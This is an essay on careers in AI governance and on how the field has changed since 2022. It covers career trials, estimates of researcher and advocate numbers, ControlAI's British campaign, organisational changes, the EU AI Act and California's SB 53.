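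If both readers trust the drafting but find the case for the amendment weak, and the lawyer found making that case a chore, policy development is probably the wrong choice. Legal research on questions set by others would suit the lawyer better, and the LawAI Fellowship, which takes lawyers and law students, would be a reasonable next step. If the lawyer most enjoyed phoning legislative staff to find out what was feasible, it would be worth trying advocacy separately.

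The overview is less helpful for the engineer, because technical work can fit almost any of its categories. A more useful question, based on the aptitudes, is whether the engineer can handle a problem that nobody has properly defined. Clarke's own example, "how good will decentralised AI training get?", is a good test. Decentralised training spreads the work over many small computing clusters. If it becomes efficient, governments will find it harder to monitor AI development by watching a few large data centres.

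The engineer spends the first ten hours breaking the question into parts and choosing the one whose answer would most affect policy. The engineer spends the other ten making a rough estimate and writing three pages that an official could understand. If a governance researcher agrees that the chosen part matters, the engineer should try more work of this kind, perhaps through SPAR, a part-time programme in which mentors supervise research projects. If the engineer made no progress until somebody else defined the question, well-scoped work, such as building tests for dangerous capabilities, is a better choice. Poor writing alone should not discourage the engineer, since Clarke thought writing was easier to improve than reasoning.

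The engineer may also be underestimating how scarce technical knowledge is. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer recalls taking a policy degree where neither the students nor the professors knew what backpropagation was, although it is the standard method for training neural networks. The developer was not particularly strong in maths but ended up helping to teach statistics.

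One trial is weak evidence, because the topic or the reader may have been a bad choice. Both people should write down beforehand what result would change their minds, and try a second project if the first is inconclusive. They should give a rejected application even less weight. gergo notes that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, often rejects promising people because their applications are poor, and that many of them get in on the third attempt.

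### Newer guides and courses

Newcomers now have far more to read than in 2022, and it can be hard to find the right resources. *Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance* (2024) is an index by someone who had come across many useful resources by chance, months too late, and found no single entry point that worked for everyone.

Several newer resources fill gaps in the overview or update it. The 2023 guide that separated industry-focused from government-focused work describes what people were working on at the time. Its author had spent nine months learning about AI safety and governance half-time and had found few texts that did this. The guide also recommends Clarke's post to anyone who has not read it. *Interactive AI Governance Map*, which gergo linked to, dates from 2024 and lets readers suggest corrections through a spreadsheet, whereas Clarke's lists of organisations show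 the field as he knew it in 2022. One of the first people to comment on the map asked for a section on grassroots campaigners such as PauseAI.

Courses offer practice and criticism, which a list cannot provide. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is free, takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, and requires participants to write and to defend their views in small groups. It covers rival proposals for governing AI and disputed questions, such as whether anyone should slow development, and ends with a unit called *Finding Your Leverage Point*. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* runs from September to December 2026 and focuses more narrowly on American policy. It combines guided discussions with weekly chances to question experts.

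The most detailed guide to finding a job is 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025. It advises people to build general skills and contacts early, work backwards from the AI problems they think most important, look for institutions with real power, prepare for sudden opportunities, and consider their strengths. It then sorts the work by institution: the White House, federal departments, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups.

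Sorting jobs by institution shows what they are like day to day. Congressional staff may work more than 60 hours a week and almost always have to choose a party, but good staffers can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Committee staff usually have more influence over legislation than staff in individual members' offices. State governments have smaller staffs with less technical expertise, so one capable person can make a large difference. Think tanks have less predictable influence, but they are good places for beginners to learn and make contacts.

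The guide gives the invented lawyer, whose memo was about a state law, information that the overview lacks. It suggests looking at the California legislature, and the agencies that implement its laws, before Washington. The engineer might consider the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. But the guide is less useful for choosing a kind of work, because one institution can contain several kinds. A committee aide, for example, may both develop a policy and persuade other offices to support it. Strategy research also has no obvious place in the guide, which lists institutions chosen for their influence on policy.

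Clarke's categories are better for deciding what to try, and the 80,000 Hours guide is better for deciding where to apply. However, the guide covers only the US, where most federal jobs require citizenship. It will also go out of date sooner than Clarke's categories. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its advice on government work, departments restructure and officials leave, so the people who matter most for AI policy may change from year to year.

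## How the field has changed since 2022

The field has grown a great deal since Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in it, but it is hard to say by how much. The most detailed count of who does what comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. For the series of essays that includes *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he used relevant organisations' websites, and to a lesser extent LinkedIn, to sort American AI governance staff by job title. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

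Some researchers also brief officials, so Green-Lowe assumed that all 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and achieve half as much per hour as a professional advocate. That subtracts the equivalent of 20 people from research and adds the equivalent of 10 to advocacy, leaving about 180 researchers and 65 advocates.

Readers can't easily check Green-Lowe's list of names, which he kept semi-private because some of the organisations value discretion. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the 10 at CAIP. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers and CAIP's as advocates would only lower the ratio to about 3.4. His treatment of policy analysts could matter more. Many of them probably do what Clarke calls policy development, but Green-Lowe put them in the same column as people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

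Green-Lowe's total of about 258 people and Clarke's estimate measure different things, so the field has not necessarily quadrupled. Clarke guessed how many people worldwide had a particular motive, while Green-Lowe counted people in one country by the work they did, deliberately including some who would not say they work on AI safety. Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors, and anyone whose organisation concentrates on recruitment, fundraising or conferences, so his count omits most of the people doing two of Clarke's six kinds of work, implementation and field-building. He also excluded GovAI, whose research staff he put at 32, because it is British.

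A year later, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, combined Green-Lowe's ratio with an estimate that about 500 people work in 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, and concluded that only about a fifth of them were trying to persuade anyone. This applies an American ratio to a worldwide total. The 500 also include government staff, about 50 of them at the European AI Office, whom Green-Lowe would have excluded.

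### Should advocates outnumber researchers?

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards. In his view, AI governance research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is well worth having if there are 1,000 builders, but it would be absurd for one of only two builders to survey full-time.

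Green-Lowe extends this into a scale of how far each job is from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators, regulators and judges are at level 0, advocates at level 1, people who draft bills at level 2, those who comment on other people's proposals at level 3, and those who forecast or theorise at level 4. The scale is close to Clarke's spectrum, starting from the applied end. But Clarke did not say which kind of work needed more people, while Green-Lowe would put most people at level 1.

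His meetings in Congress convinced him that politicians need basic information more than clever proposals. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

Green-Lowe also puts the argument as a rough formula. The value of the field's work is Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. But Q can also be negative, and then more advocacy does more harm. Muehlhauser worried about this in 2021, as did Clarke a year later. The comparison with surveyors leaves out this danger, because a poor survey wastes some land, but building from it is usually no worse than building nothing.

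Green-Lowe answers that so much uncertainty is appropriate only when a field is very young. He points out that Muehlhauser wrote in 2023 that much had changed, and that Muehlhauser by then tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe would drop the "tentatively". The policies he wants would all give a company a reason to consult an outsider, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He argues that we can know the right amount of regulation is more than zero without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047. This is a good reply to people who want no rules, but it does not show that any particular rule would do more good than harm.

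One of Green-Lowe's commenters gave an example of advocacy backfiring. Experts took technical proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into an executive order on AI, and Republicans turned against an issue that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought their opposition was weak and might not last. He blamed advocates for supporting a measure that only one party had endorsed, and said the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly while making later policies harder to pass. His account implies that advocates may have made things worse by getting what they asked for, but he still maintained that advocacy to both parties is harmless.

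The head of CeSIA, who admits having a stake in the question, wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. The essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimated that a strong international agreement could cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt has since raised the 7% to about 19%. Political will would be very valuable under either estimate, but such a large revision shows how much still depends on one person's judgement.

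The same essay replies to several critics. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early laws will lock in bad rules, partly because he doubts the US government's competence. The essay replies that Ball thinks catastrophe is unlikely, and that if the chance were closer to 50%, doing nothing would be much more dangerous than passing a flawed law. Richard Ngo objects that alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to join the race, as it did with the founding of OpenAI. The head of CeSIA partly agrees but says that advocates now have plenty of specific requests. A commenter raised a more basic doubt about whether the safety practices that advocates already recommend would be enough. If they would not, the field still needs researchers to find better ones.

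### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried doing much more advocacy. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and talk openly about extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that they had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 supported the campaign, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. He recalls experts warning that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. He now thinks persuading lawmakers is easier than getting their attention, informing them or finding something useful for each of them to do.

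A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 supporters in the 650-member House of Commons. The commenter looked up what five of those MPs had said about AI and found one speech on superintelligence. A motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs, so a few dozen signatures might show only that some MPs dislike AI.

Two members of Torchbearer Community (2026), a group that works with ControlAI, reported that the campaign had grown to 125 signatories by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work, starting with no contacts. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters later signed.

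The two authors compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They declared their conflict of interest, but they chose the comparisons themselves. One was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which had far more staff and took three and a half years, but led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not yet considered it when the two authors wrote.

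The signatories have not yet got the binding regulation they asked for. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that the British AI bill has stalled. ControlAI has disproved the claim that lawmakers won't sign a warning about extinction, but it has not yet shown that their signatures lead to a law.

### New organisations and a new name

Clarke's lists of organisations are out of date. He named the Future of Humanity Institute under both strategy and tactics research, but it closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's website, the closure resulted from a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its staff's contracts.

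Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had begun to advise many donors, while outsiders still saw it as an arm of a single foundation, Good Ventures. It remains a very large funder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including technical researchers. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

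The Legal Priorities Project, which Clarke listed under tactics research, is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, its founders looked into other problems, such as pandemic preparedness, before settling on AI. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, is its director of research. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records growth from 20 to 28 core staff in a year.

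Governments have also hired their own specialists. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Transformer identified Paul Christiano as its head of safety. Clarke had cited Christiano's writing on the sources of existential risk as an example of strategy research, so Christiano has moved from the foundational end of Clarke's spectrum to the applied end.

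These groups now use the word "longtermist" less often to describe themselves. The EA Forum page *Institute for Law and AI*, last edited in August 2024, describes LawAI's purpose as reducing existential risk and helping future generations flourish. In its 2025 report, LawAI instead says it promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". A literature review on its website calls the field "advanced AI governance".

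Nobody seems to have announced this change, and the reasons people give mostly explain the related habit of not mentioning catastrophe. Green-Lowe wrote that some groups want to look like mainstream think tanks and that others fear attacks from politicians. He thought this was a mistake, because an official who takes such a group for an ordinary think tank has no reason to call it in an AI emergency. The head of CeSIA admitted removing the website's page about risks, which made the think tank look more institutional, and later regretted it. The newer name is also more accurate, since Clarke agreed in 2022 that many of the people he listed were not longtermists.

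### Laws, evaluators and lawsuits

Far more applied work exists now than in 2022. The EU's AI Act was still a draft then, and Clarke's example of policy work on it was the feedback that effective altruist organisations had sent to the EU. The Act came into force in August 2024. The final version includes rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft lacked, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The early feedback may not explain this addition, because ChatGPT appeared between the two versions and gave legislators a separate reason to make it.

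Legislators then amended the Act before all of it had taken effect. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images.

Advocates still have work to do after a law passes, although Clarke's spectrum puts advocacy before implementation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The head of CeSIA fears that without political pressure the Commission may impose no meaningful penalties, even on companies that plainly break the rules.

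AI companies have let outsiders test their models. METR, a non-profit, specialises in evaluating the most advanced ones, and Apollo Research has tested some of OpenAI's models before release.

Clarke assigned implementation to civil servants and corporations, and METR's staff belong to neither group. They do much of what a government inspector does, but they lack an inspector's legal powers and rely on a company's consent. They also come from a small community. Transformer noted that METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies, which can look like a conflict of interest even when everyone acts in good faith.

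A lawsuit would be harder to classify. For example, a consumer group might ask a California court to block further development of the most advanced models under the state's existing laws against unfair business practices.

Clarke's closest category is advocacy, because the group would be trying to get someone with authority to act. However, the group would be asking a judge to apply existing California laws, so the suit looks more like an attempt to force implementation. If the group won, the wording of the court's order would matter as much as the wording of a regulation, so its lawyers would also be doing something like policy development. Green-Lowe's scale is simpler to apply, since he puts people who file lawsuits at level 1 and judges at level 0. If the group cared only about today's consumers, the suit would not count as longtermist work under Clarke's definition, even though a halt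 would be one of the largest changes anyone in the field could hope for.

### From a 2023 paper to a California law

California now has a law much like one that researchers had been recommending, though it is difficult to show that their research caused it. The law is at least one plausible counterexample to the 2022 comment doubting that any idea in AI governance had gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

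In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) began with the strategic judgement that the most capable models could develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers would struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities would spread quickly. They concluded that governments should set safety standards, require companies to report information, and make sure companies comply. Companies would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine their models, and watch for new dangers afterwards. In Clarke's terms, the paper combines strategy research with tactics research. Jess Whittlestone, whom Clarke had thanked for her help with the overview, was a co-author.

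Policy development came next. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener put these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

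The later steps are well documented. The legislature mentioned the expert group in the findings that introduce SB 53, and Wiener said he had drawn on its report. The advocacy groups Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project formally sponsored the bill.

The 2023 paper's main connection to SB 53 is that it came first. Both focus on "frontier" models and on assessing their risks, but by 2025 Wiener could have found the same ideas elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul other companies had promised to do the same, so SB 53 partly made an existing industry practice a legal requirement. The law also lacks some of the paper's stronger measures, such as requiring developers to let outsiders examine a model before release.

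Drafting notes or interviews with the people who wrote the bill could show whether they used the paper. Even then, it might be impossible to say how much any one group contributed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the CeSIA essay, says that many recent policy successes depended on years of half-visible work, and that officials were sometimes convinced because several groups had independently told them the same thing.
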